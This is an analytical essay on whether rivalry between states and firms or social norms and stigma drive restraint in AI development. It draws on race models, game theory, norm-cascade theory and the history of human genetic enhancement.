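# Competitive Pressure and Social Norms as Drivers of Restraint in AI and Other Powerful Technologies

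## The two claims and what would count as evidence

An actor shows restraint when it does not develop a technology, delays it or leaves it unused, despite being able to pursue it and having some reason to want it. The actor may be a state, a company, a laboratory or a single scientist. Restraint matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because companies and governments are building systems that some of their own builders call dangerous. Many people think rivalry between states and between companies will override any reluctance to continue. Others answer that stigma and social norms have held back valuable technologies before, with human genetic enhancement as a leading example, and could hold back AI.

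Competitive pressure is the incentive to go ahead because a rival may gain if one does not. It takes the form of security competition between states and commercial competition between firms. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who break it. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on someone who breaks a norm, from a cold reception at a conference to a ruined career or a prison term. Stigma is the loss of standing suffered by people who break a norm or whom others merely link to a disapproved activity. A taboo is a norm so strong that people hardly treat the forbidden act as an option, so a company's board, for example, never gets as far as voting on it.

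### The competition claim

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, briefly made the competition claim on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025. The host asked him whether the bigger danger might be too much regulation and too little progress. Amodei replied that he took the risks seriously but did not favour a pause, because "it's just not possible". He said that geopolitical adversaries would keep building and that he already had "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me". In 2026, he called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models.

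These are two separate obstacles, and only the adversaries are competitive pressure in the strict sense. The investors who supplied the capital would resist a halt even if Anthropic had no rivals, since a monopoly's shareholders also lose money when it stops selling. The remark is also a forecast by the head of a company that would be hurt by a pause, so it is better evidence of what people in the industry believed than of what is possible.

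In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that if one company stops, others will build the same thing nearly as fast. He also argues that if every company in the democracies stops, authoritarian countries will carry on, and nobody has a means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop.

The strong form of the competition claim is that security and economic rivalry outweigh every other incentive, so restraint fails. The weak form is only that rivalry increases what people give up by holding back. Speakers often switch between the two, and Amodei did so within a single answer on the podcast. He called a pause impossible, then proposed safety measures that might slow AI "a little bit" and compared them to accepting 9% economic growth instead of 10% and buying insurance with the difference. This comparison fits the weak form, because people can choose to accept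 slower growth.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, described the pessimists' case in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). On this view, no actor will hold back alone because the technology offers too large an advantage, and actors will not hold back together because they cannot easily negotiate, monitor and enforce a worldwide ban on something that changes fast and has both civil and military uses. Maas thought this reading of history too gloomy, but he conceded that AI lacks some features that seem to have helped in the past. Several abandoned technologies needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell along the way, whereas AI companies have products to sell at every stage.

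### The norms claim

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, made the opposing case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). She objected to the idea that technology follows an inevitable path. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. The list included nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. One example was a US ban on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The ban lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s, by her account.

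She concluded that people make real choices about technology, against economic forces "feebler than commonly thought". She supported this with a case in which nobody was trying to slow anything down. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but no one made a serious effort to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The example weakens the idea that valuable inventions inevitably get developed, but it also weakens the norms claim. If a valuable drug can go undeveloped for eleven years when no one disapproves of it, then disapproval may have little to do with why a technology that people do disapprove of goes undeveloped.

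Grace also suggested that restraint could spread through social norms, without the world treaty that critics tend to picture and that every party would have an incentive to break. She pointed out that norms already coordinate people in everyday life. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among those who think it handsome, because it is not done. Some rules of polite speech persist although few people agree with the reasons for them, because enforcers shame those who break them and others join in for fear of being shamed themselves. If people came to condemn AI progress broadly, she argued, their condemnation would influence which jobs people take, the policies of laboratories and national laws. Countries might converge on similar rules without an agreement.

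Part of her essay's argument doesn't depend on norms. Almost nobody eats sand, because nobody wants to. Similarly, if building a certain AI system would probably kill everyone, including its builders, then not building it is in their own interest, and they need only good information to hold back. Restraint of that kind would refute the strong competition claim without supporting the norms claim.

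### How norms and laws differ, and how they work together

A legislature can pass a law and repeal it months later, and officials enforce it through courts and police. Social norms usually grow out of people's dealings with one another, and nobody can change them by decree. In the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) summarises, a person prefers to follow a norm provided she believes both that others follow it and that they think she ought to.

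Both conditions concern other people's minds, so a norm can differ from what people privately believe. The same encyclopedia entry describes a study in which all the landlords said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. A norm against a technology could likewise persist after people stop believing in it. It could also collapse quickly once people discover that their colleagues never objected to it. Behaviour alone does not show that a norm exists, because people may act the same way regardless of what they expect others to do or think, as most do when they brush their teeth each morning.

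Laws and norms strengthen each other. Rick Korzekwa reviewed three case studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, first published in April 2023, and concluded that norms discourage a technology most strongly when combined with enforceable regulation. Public outrage often leads to the regulation. The law then defines what is forbidden, and the norm adds consequences well beyond the legal penalty. Korzekwa imagined Pfizer deliberately infecting volunteers with covid to test its vaccine, in defiance of the US drug regulator and medical ethics. He supposed that losing its standing in medicine would have hurt the company more than any fines, and that it might not have survived. This is conjecture, but it illustrates how he thought laws and norms work together.

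There are limits to how well norms and rules work together. Korzekwa noted that governments and companies will do things most people consider unethical if they think they can keep them secret. A norm of obeying the rules also depends on violations being easy to see. It soon becomes obvious when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but a datacenter training a new AI system may look much like one updating a search engine.

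### Five questions to ask of any case

A small piece of algebra shows what a convincing case would look like. Let *V* be the value that an actor expects to capture from a technology, meaning the share of the benefit that goes to the actor and not to society at large. Let *R* be what the actor expects to lose if a rival goes ahead and it does not. Let *C* be the ordinary cost of proceeding, including money, the chance of failure and any harm to the actor itself. Let *S* be the cost of breaking the norm. Without the norm, the actor proceeds if *V* + *R* is greater than *C*. With the norm, it holds back if *V* + *R* is less than *C* + *S*. The norm has therefore made the difference only when

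*C* < *V* + *R* < *C* + *S*.

The strong competition claim amounts to saying that, for powerful technologies, *R* is so large that no realistic *S* can satisfy the right-hand side. The weak claim says that *R* is above zero, so a norm has to be that much stronger to hold. Nobody can measure most of these quantities after the event, and historical cases call for rougher questions:

1. Was the technology feasible?
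2. Was it valuable?
3. Could the actor capture the value?
4. Was a rival close?
5. Would restraint have happened without the norm?

Suppose a drug company shelves a pill that lets healthy people work for three days without sleep. Doctors had condemned the pill, newspapers had attacked it, and the company's directors say they listened. This is strong evidence that a norm can overcome competitive pressure only if the company gave up a competitive advantage by shelving the pill. The pill may have poisoned the animals in every trial, leaving the company with no usable product to give up. It may have worked, but tired people on it may have made so many mistakes that no employer would pay for it. It may have been very useful but easy for any manufacturer to copy, so that employers and the public would have gained while the company bore the expense. Or perhaps no other firm was within ten years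 of a similar drug, and the company could wait at no risk. In that last case, the critics may well have changed the directors' minds, but there was no competitive pressure to overcome, so we would learn little about whether a norm can restrain a company with close rivals.

Even if the pill was safe, profitable and hard to copy, and a competitor was months behind, the company's lawyers might have blocked it because they feared lawsuits after the first fatal car crash. In that case, the doctors' protest, though loud, would not have been why the company held the pill back.

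AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* builds some of these tests into its definition of a case. A "resisted technological temptation" is a situation in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would not directly fall on that actor. How much value the actor could have expected to capture has been the hardest part to establish. In his review for AI Impacts, Korzekwa put the benefits at stake in the three cases at hundreds of billions to trillions of dollars, but could not say whether any particular actor faced a temptation nearer $10 billion or $1 trillion. He called this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. He also expected developers to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, so success in restraining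 those technologies may overstate how well a norm could restrain AI.

The question about rivals is harder to answer because actors respond to the rivals they believe they have, which can include imaginary ones and leave out real ones. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs and hinted at German interest in uranium. The letter helped to bring about the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb before Germany did. But Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one, as Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) recounts.

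A "no" can also mislead, because a norm may have caused it. Opponents of experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, object that no one has shown it to be safe, but Korzekwa observed that the evidence is missing because opponents have blocked the research. Decades later, such a technology looks like an immature idea that was never worth pursuing. Similarly, there may be no close rival because the norm restrained rivals too. An assessment should therefore answer the first four questions for the time when the norm took hold, and estimate how far ordinary investment would have advanced the technology afterwards.

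People leave technologies unused for many reasons other than norms. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay describes how the English went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. He attributes the decline of the electric car after the 1900s to taste, as drivers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. A sceptic would reply that poor batteries explain the decline without any appeal to culture, and such disputes are typical of the field.

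Collections of cases have further weaknesses. Maas assembled about 160 candidates for delay or restraint, many of which still need analysis, and Grace drew partly on his work for her own list, so the two lists are not independent evidence. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* separates three investigated cases from a longer set of merely plausible ones, which includes the genetic engineering of humans. All these collections began with a search for technologies that people did not pursue, so they leave out those that people condemned but built anyway. A single well-documented case from such a list could refute the strong competition claim, but showing that norms often succeed would also require counting the failures.

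### When competition enforces a norm

The two claims can both be true of the same company, because rivals compete for staff, customers and partners as well as for the technology. Suppose two firms hire from the same small pool of skilled researchers, most of whom find a certain project shameful. A firm that takes on the project must pay higher wages or lose staff to its rival, which gains by staying out. Commercial competition then raises *S*, what a firm loses by breaking the norm, and fiercer competition for staff raises it further. Competition for customers who dislike the project, or for hospitals and universities that will not work with a disgraced partner, has the same effect.

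This works only where the rivals depend on people who share the norm and can see who breaks it. Norms tend to be local. Korzekwa remarked, for example, that nuclear power is much more acceptable in France than in Italy. A foreign competitor that recruits from other universities and sells to other customers may face no sanction. Scientific communities are a partial exception, because their members and their influence cross borders. States also care about reputation, and Maas found a few cases in which concern for international standing seems to have contributed to restraint. Competition for staff can also discourage restraint, because if the best researchers want above all to work on the most advanced systems, a firm that holds back will lose them.

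## What theory predicts about races and norms

### Competition as a selection process

People often turn technologies down, so the strong competition claim holds only if some mechanism undoes their refusals. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed one, which he called military–economic adaptationism. He was defending a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars who study individual inventions closely tend to reject that view because they find people arguing and choosing at every step. Dafoe held that both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale of analysis.

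His mechanism works much like natural selection. Suppose ten neighbouring kingdoms learn how to cast a better cannon, and one kingdom's council refuses it as dishonourable. The council is free to refuse, but if the neighbours are aggressive, then a century later either one of them has conquered the kingdom or a more frightened council has bought the cannon. Over two centuries the cannon spreads across the whole region, even if nobody wanted that result. Economic competition can have the same effect, because a firm that declines a cheaper way of making its goods can go bankrupt.

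This reasoning holds only if rivals compete hard enough that laggards lose out, and if the technology gives its owner real military or economic strength, which many admired inventions don't. Adopting it late must also put a rival at a disadvantage, since otherwise a cautious kingdom could wait and buy the cannon on the eve of war. Finally, at least one rival must go ahead, because if all ten kingdoms refuse, none of them gains an edge. A norm that binds every serious competitor therefore prevents selection against restraint, but if it binds only half of them, that half declines.

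Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that the structure of the international system affects how intensely states compete, and that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They study the spread of existing technologies, mostly from abroad, rather than the invention of new ones. If they are right, restraint should be easier in decades when security competition is weaker.

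Dafoe's argument depends on selection among competing societies, which usually takes a long time. A ten-year delay would barely show in a history of cannon, but someone who wants to slow AI may want only ten years. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that competing societies could give up a useful technology permanently, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could delay it. The exception would be a technology so powerful that its first owner could dominate everyone else, because a single round of competition would then decide the outcome. Race models usually assume a technology of this kind.

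### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Later papers still use this model as their starting point. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

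When μ is small, the teams' capabilities differ little and cutting corners on safety can decide the race. When μ is large, skill matters more. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

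They begin with total ignorance, where no team knows even its own capability. This sounds odd, but they think it close to the truth for AI, because groups know their staff and budgets without knowing how hard the problem is. Suppose all teams have the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth the safety level times *e*, so the expected gain is ε × safety × *e*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which makes an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

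safety = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at complete safety if μ is at least *e* × *n*. With two bitter enemies and μ = 1, each team settles at a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams it is 80%. If the two enemies halve their enmity, it drops to zero.

These results depend on what teams know about each other's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports similar behaviour in a laboratory race, where people chose the unsafe option more often when they fell behind. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its lead over the runner-up, Δ, determines how careful it can be. To draw level, the runner-up would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's, and winning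 that way would be worth the leader's safety minus Δ. Letting the leader win is worth the leader's safety times (1 − *e*). These two values are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would gain by cutting its own safety to compete. Between bitter enemies (*e* = 1), a leader who is ahead by 0.1 keeps a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

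The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | μ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows nothing has to choose one safety level for all situations, including the many in which it would have won comfortably or lost anyway, so most of the extra risk it could take would not change the result. A team with more information can limit its risks to the situations where they matter. Under public knowledge, the danger falls only in proportion to 1/μ, because close finishes remain fairly common even when skill matters a great deal. When teams know only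 their own capability, the winner takes large risks only if all *n* teams happen to be weak, which becomes rare much faster, in proportion to 1/μ*ⁿ*.

Public knowledge can nevertheless be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low, as with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1. Halving enmity doubles the leader's precautions when everyone can see its lead, but raises precautions by only a third when two teams know only their own capabilities.

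More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, and they note that keeping capabilities secret could hinder that trust. Their finding about information concerns knowledge of capabilities. The model leaves out knowledge of whether a rival has kept its precautions, which an inspector could confirm, so the finding is not an argument against verifying an agreement.

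A larger omission is that no team in the model can decline to build the AI. The model therefore shows how competition reduces precautions among teams that have already decided to go ahead, but not whether competition would override a decision to stop. It also includes no regulator, public or profession that could punish a careless team.

### A worked game

In a simpler game, the players can hold back, and a norm can influence whether they do. Players A and B each choose to restrain or race. The table gives A's payoff first.

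| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. The same payoffs apply to B, so each player does better by racing whatever the other does, and game theorists say that racing dominates. Both players therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the strong competition claim amounts to saying that powerful technologies always put rivals in it.

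A norm that imposes a sanction *s* on whoever races lowers the payoff from racing alone to 4 − *s* and the payoff from racing against another racer to 1 − *s*. Once *s* exceeds 1, restraint is better whether or not the other side races, so it dominates. Nobody then races, and a researcher looking for punished offenders would find none. This makes the norm's effectiveness hard to observe from outside.

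The sanction needed to prevent racing grows with the stakes. If all the original payoffs are multiplied by *k*, a player gains *k* by racing instead of 1, so only a sanction above *k* will stop it. If a new technology is worth a hundred times as much as one that a profession once gave up, the minimum sanction must also be a hundred times heavier. Governments can raise fines to match, but a profession can do little more to a scientist than end their career. Past cases of restraint are therefore weak evidence about AI unless the stakes were comparable or the sanction was much heavier than it needed to be.

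Suppose instead that a sanction of 2 falls on A alone, perhaps because only A's engineers and customers care about the norm. A now does better to hold back whatever B does, since 3 is better than 2 if B holds back and 0 is better than −1 if B races. B faces no sanction and races, so it gets 4 and A gets 0, less than the 1 A would have had without any norm. A therefore has reason to weaken the norm at home or to spread it to B, whereas B does best by praising A's restraint and continuing to race. Critics who say that a pause in democratic countries would help authoritarian ones have this version of the game in mind.

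The players' incentives change if racing endangers everyone. If the sanction is removed and both players lose *c* whenever either one races, racing alone yields 4 − *c*. When *c* is above 1, this is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so a player who expects the other to restrain will restrain too. A player who expects the other to race will suffer the harm either way, so it will race and get 1 − *c* rather than restrain and get −*c*. The game then has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and each player's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

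If A thinks B will restrain with probability *p*, A does better to restrain when *p* is greater than 1/*c*. With *c* = 2, A must think B more likely than not to restrain. With *c* = 10, a chance above 10% is enough. Fear of a shared disaster thus reduces the trust that restraint requires, but some trust is still needed. A sanction below 1 is too weak to work alone, but it reduces the required probability further. With *c* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, that probability falls from 50% to 25%. Without a sanction, restraint would be A's better choice even when B races only if A, by racing as well, would cause itself more than 1 of further harm.

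Repetition can also sustain restraint, even without a norm or a shared danger. If A and B play the original game repeatedly, and each will always race once the other has raced, then a player who cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. Restraint holds if the players give the next round at least a third of the weight they give the present one. But they must be able to see who cheated, and there must be later rounds. A technology that lets its first owner dominate all rivals would remove the chance to retaliate.

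### How norms form and unravel

In the game, the sanction already exists, but in practice someone has to create it. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how international norms develop in a three-stage life cycle. In the first stage, campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that some accepted practice is wrong. These campaigners usually need an organisation to work from, and most governments that adopt the norm early do so for domestic reasons. If enough states adopt it, the norm passes a tipping point and a cascade begins, in which governments adopt it mainly to be accepted by other governments, often with little pressure from their own citizens. Many norms never reach the last stage, in which people take the norm for granted, and lawyers and officials learn it in their training and apply it out of habit.

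Finnemore and Sikkink thought that tipping rarely happens before about a third of states have adopted a norm. The worked game shows why a tipping point might exist. Suppose each of many players gains 1 by racing, and the sanction on a racer is three times the share of the other players who restrain. (The number three is chosen to put the tipping point at a third.) While fewer than a third restrain, the sanction is below 1, so each player does better to race. Above a third, the sanction exceeds the gain, so each does better to restrain, and each new adherent raises the sanction the others would face for racing. If the technology is worth twice as much, the tipping point rises to two thirds. If it is worth more than three times as much, there is no tipping point, because the sanction is smaller than the gain even when all the others restrain.

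Finnemore and Sikkink added that it matters which states adopt the norm, since some are critical to its purpose. This is very important for AI, because a third of the world's governments could condemn a dangerous kind of AI even if none of them had companies able to build it. Their condemnation might still affect countries whose companies can build it, through reputation or trade, but it would not directly limit the race.

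Because a sanction of this kind depends on how many take part, it can shrink as fast as it grew. People differ in how many breaches of a norm they will tolerate before they stop following it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that a small change in one person's tolerance can change what the whole group does. Suppose ten laboratories are observing a voluntary pause. One will resume work whatever the others do, another once it sees one laboratory working, another once it sees two, and so on up to nine. The first defection then leads all the others to resume, one at a time. But if the second laboratory waits for two defections instead of one, the first resumes alone and the other nine keep to the pause. The two groups would look almost identical in a survey of attitudes, so it would be hard to predict which norm was about to collapse.

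Bicchieri distinguishes between expecting others to comply with a norm and expecting them to disapprove of breaches, which helps explain why some breaches do more damage than others. Any visible breach weakens people's belief that others comply. If colleagues and governments punish it, they confirm that they still disapprove, and the norm may recover. If they ignore it, people lose both expectations. A secret breach doesn't weaken these expectations until someone discovers it, but where secrecy is easy, suspicion alone can do so. An official who keeps saying that every rival is racing also gives listeners a reason to expect defection, even if no rival has raced.

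### Self-interest as a reason to pause

Some recent papers argue that states could hold back from building superintelligence without any norm, because racing is bad for the state that races. Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in practically every economically relevant field. In the worked game, their claim is that *c* is large.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, is one such paper. According to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, it treats the race as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state because a race maximises the danger of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. The premise may well be right, but the conclusion is too strong, because mutual racing is still an equilibrium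 when *c* is large. A rational government that is sure its rival will race may race as well. To rule that out, one must show that joining a race already under way adds enough danger to outweigh the chance of winning it.

Roussel and colleagues address this with a formal model in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. Winning after a pause carries no such risk. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage, or nothing if the winner takes all. Losing control harms both states by *L*, which can be larger than 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, the worst possible outcome was a bitter enemy's victory.

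If the two states are level and the winner takes all, a mutual pause gives each an even chance of a safe win, worth 0.5. In the paper's main example, a state that races alone raises its chance of winning to 82%, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*L*). This is less than 0.5 when *L* is above about 1.6, so neither state then wants to break a mutual pause. But a state that pauses while its rival races has only an 18% chance of winning, and it will choose to pause only if *L* is above about 8.9.

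The outcome therefore depends on *L*, how bad the states think a loss of control would be relative to how good a safe win would be. When *L* is below 1.6, both states race (Preemption). Between 1.6 and 8.9, they could settle on both pausing or both racing (Trust). Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). If losing safely is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9.

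The remaining case, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. For example, when the frontrunner's lead is a third larger than the speed gained by racing, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races if *L* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. This resembles the worked game with a one-sided sanction, except that the frontrunner gives up little by pausing, since it still wins 62% of the time.

The argument depends heavily on the 15%. That figure is based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, but the relevant estimate in the model is the one governments hold. If officials put the risk at 1% and still think racing would bring the same gain in speed, the lower threshold jumps from 1.6 to about 38. The paper's own formulas obscure this sensitivity because they make the gain in speed shrink along with the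 risk, which raises the threshold only to 3.8. At the other extreme, a government that truly expected a 15% chance of human extinction would presumably put *L* far above 8.9 and stop without waiting for its rival. Whether self-interest favours a pause therefore depends mostly on what officials believe, and the strategic analysis adds less than it first seems to.

When both states pause in the model, one of them still wins, safely and for certain. The model therefore compares a reckless race with a perfectly careful one, rather than with a true moratorium (an agreed or declared halt). If a real halt left neither state with superintelligence, and each valued that outcome at zero, the threshold for keeping a mutual pause would rise from 1.6 to 5.7. It would rise less if governments valued the status quo above zero.

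The paper's treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. The paper finds that a pause is easier to sustain when it is uncertain whether superintelligence is possible. In its equations, however, someone always builds superintelligence, and greater uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict. To represent real doubt about whether anyone can succeed, the model would need to include an outcome in which nobody does.

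The paper acknowledges other simplifications. The game happens once, between two states, with no option of racing more carefully, and it ends when the first superintelligence appears. In reality, the loser might carry on and build its own. A government that faces elections every four years may also fail to pursue its country's long-term interest. As evidence that the perceived danger is rising, the paper cites open letters, opinion polls, the British AI safety summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that governments then set up, but none of these stopped a company from training a model. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

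Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use history and international relations theory, without equations, to argue that a country racing for superintelligence could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. They draw on the idea of a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind and both end up less secure. AI seems likely to produce a severe security dilemma because estimates of what an AI system can do are often wrong, whereas inspectors can count missiles and aircraft. Two governments may therefore each believe they are ahead, or each fear a sudden defeat. In the worked game, one side's defensive moves lower *p*, the other side's confidence that the first will show restraint.

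Of these dangers, defeat is the weakest argument for restraint, because a country that stays out while its rival races is even more likely to lose than one that competes. The argument works only if American restraint would keep China from racing, so the authors argue that China does not appear, at least in public, to be racing for superintelligence. They also doubt that either nuclear power would attack the other over an AI programme that the attacker's leaders regard as science fiction, though they think this could change if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Leaders who did not take the technology seriously would be less likely to go to war over it, but they would also see too little danger in losing control of it for self-interest to make them pause.

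In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the same dangers. He wanted the United States to race to build a lead, then use part of that lead to make its AI safe. The models give him some support. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* can take more precautions the further ahead it is, and the frontrunner in the Subversion case can pause and still expect to win, so the size of the American lead over China matters to his case. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan also requires China not to attack first, and then to accept American terms or yield to force with tolerable losses. It further requires an American government that would choose to use its lead for safety, and they doubt the Trump administration would.

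They are not confident that a treaty would work either. States might be unable to verify a halt or unwilling to accept the monitoring it needs. In the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, and a pact between two governments would then leave out many of the people able to build it. They place more hope in sharing research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. Sharing AI safety research makes a disaster less likely whoever wins the race, and it doesn't require either side to trust the other to stop.

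## Human genetic enhancement

Human genetic enhancement appears to support the claim that social norms can restrain powerful technologies. Any country would benefit greatly from cleverer and healthier citizens, yet scientists and lawmakers have mostly condemned attempts to produce them by altering genes. But the term covers several technologies that differ in what they can do, who would benefit from them and what the law allows.

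### Editing and selection

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change passes to later generations. Doctors could use it to prevent disease, for example by correcting the single faulty gene that causes Huntington's disease, or for enhancement, such as making a healthy child cleverer or stronger. In embryo selection, which involves no editing, a couple with several embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) pay a company to read the embryos' genes, then choose which one to implant.

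The line between prevention and enhancement isn't sharp. The US National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) gives the example of a treatment that builds muscle, which restores a patient with muscular dystrophy but enhances a healthy person. Many people with only an average risk of heart disease take drugs to lower their cholesterol, and this is usually considered prevention. If a norm permits prevention and forbids enhancement, a company could therefore describe an enhancement as prevention. The public does distinguish between the two. In a 2016 poll that the Academies cite, 26% of Americans thought it should be legal to change an unborn baby's genes to reduce its risk of serious disease, but only 11% thought it should be legal to do so to improve the baby's intelligence or physical traits.

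### How the norm formed

Disapproval of human genetic enhancement is older than the technology. In the early twentieth century, the eugenics movement tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, and it led to forced sterilisation and mass murder. Many people fear its return, as the geneticist Shai Carmi's lab notes in *Questions and answers on our paper*. Defenders of enhancement reply that parents would now choose freely. In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that this makes less difference than they suppose, because if people have a moral obligation to have the best possible children, it is hard to explain why parents should be free to refuse.

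The gene-editing tool CRISPR turned these old fears into a practical concern. In 2015 scientists used it on 86 human embryos that could not have developed into babies, setting off a worldwide debate (de Araujo 2017, *Editing the Genome of Human Beings*). That December, the American and Chinese science academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. The organisers concluded that it would be irresponsible to create a baby from an edited embryo until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed that the use was appropriate. Like the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss genetic engineering, they had no legal power to enforce their conclusion.

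The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the norm three years later. At the second summit, in 2018, he claimed to have edited the genomes of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, to make them resistant to HIV (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The girls had no disease to cure, and according to *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026), their edits matched no known natural variant, so nobody could check the effects in people who already carried the same variants.

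The breach strengthened the 2015 norm. Other scientists condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. He had announced the births himself to his peers, which suggests that he expected a warmer reception. The norm was conditional, so any scientist could decide that the conditions had been met, but the outcry and the prison sentence made that much harder. In 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a moratorium on making genetically modified children (Genetic Literacy Project, *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing*, 2019). In 2021, China amended its criminal law to make implanting a gene-edited embryo a crime.

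American law restricts the use of edited embryos indirectly. A company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test a medical treatment on people, and Congress forbids the agency to consider any experiment that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress attaches this ban to a yearly spending bill, so it lapses unless legislators renew it. The ban does not cover private laboratory research on embryos that nobody will implant.

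In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They argued that the technique was unsafe, that no compelling medical need justified it and that society had not agreed to it. They also proposed that governments strengthen their bans, that institutions deny funding and academic rewards to scientists who went ahead, and that suppliers restrict access to equipment and materials. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*), though it may influence legislatures.

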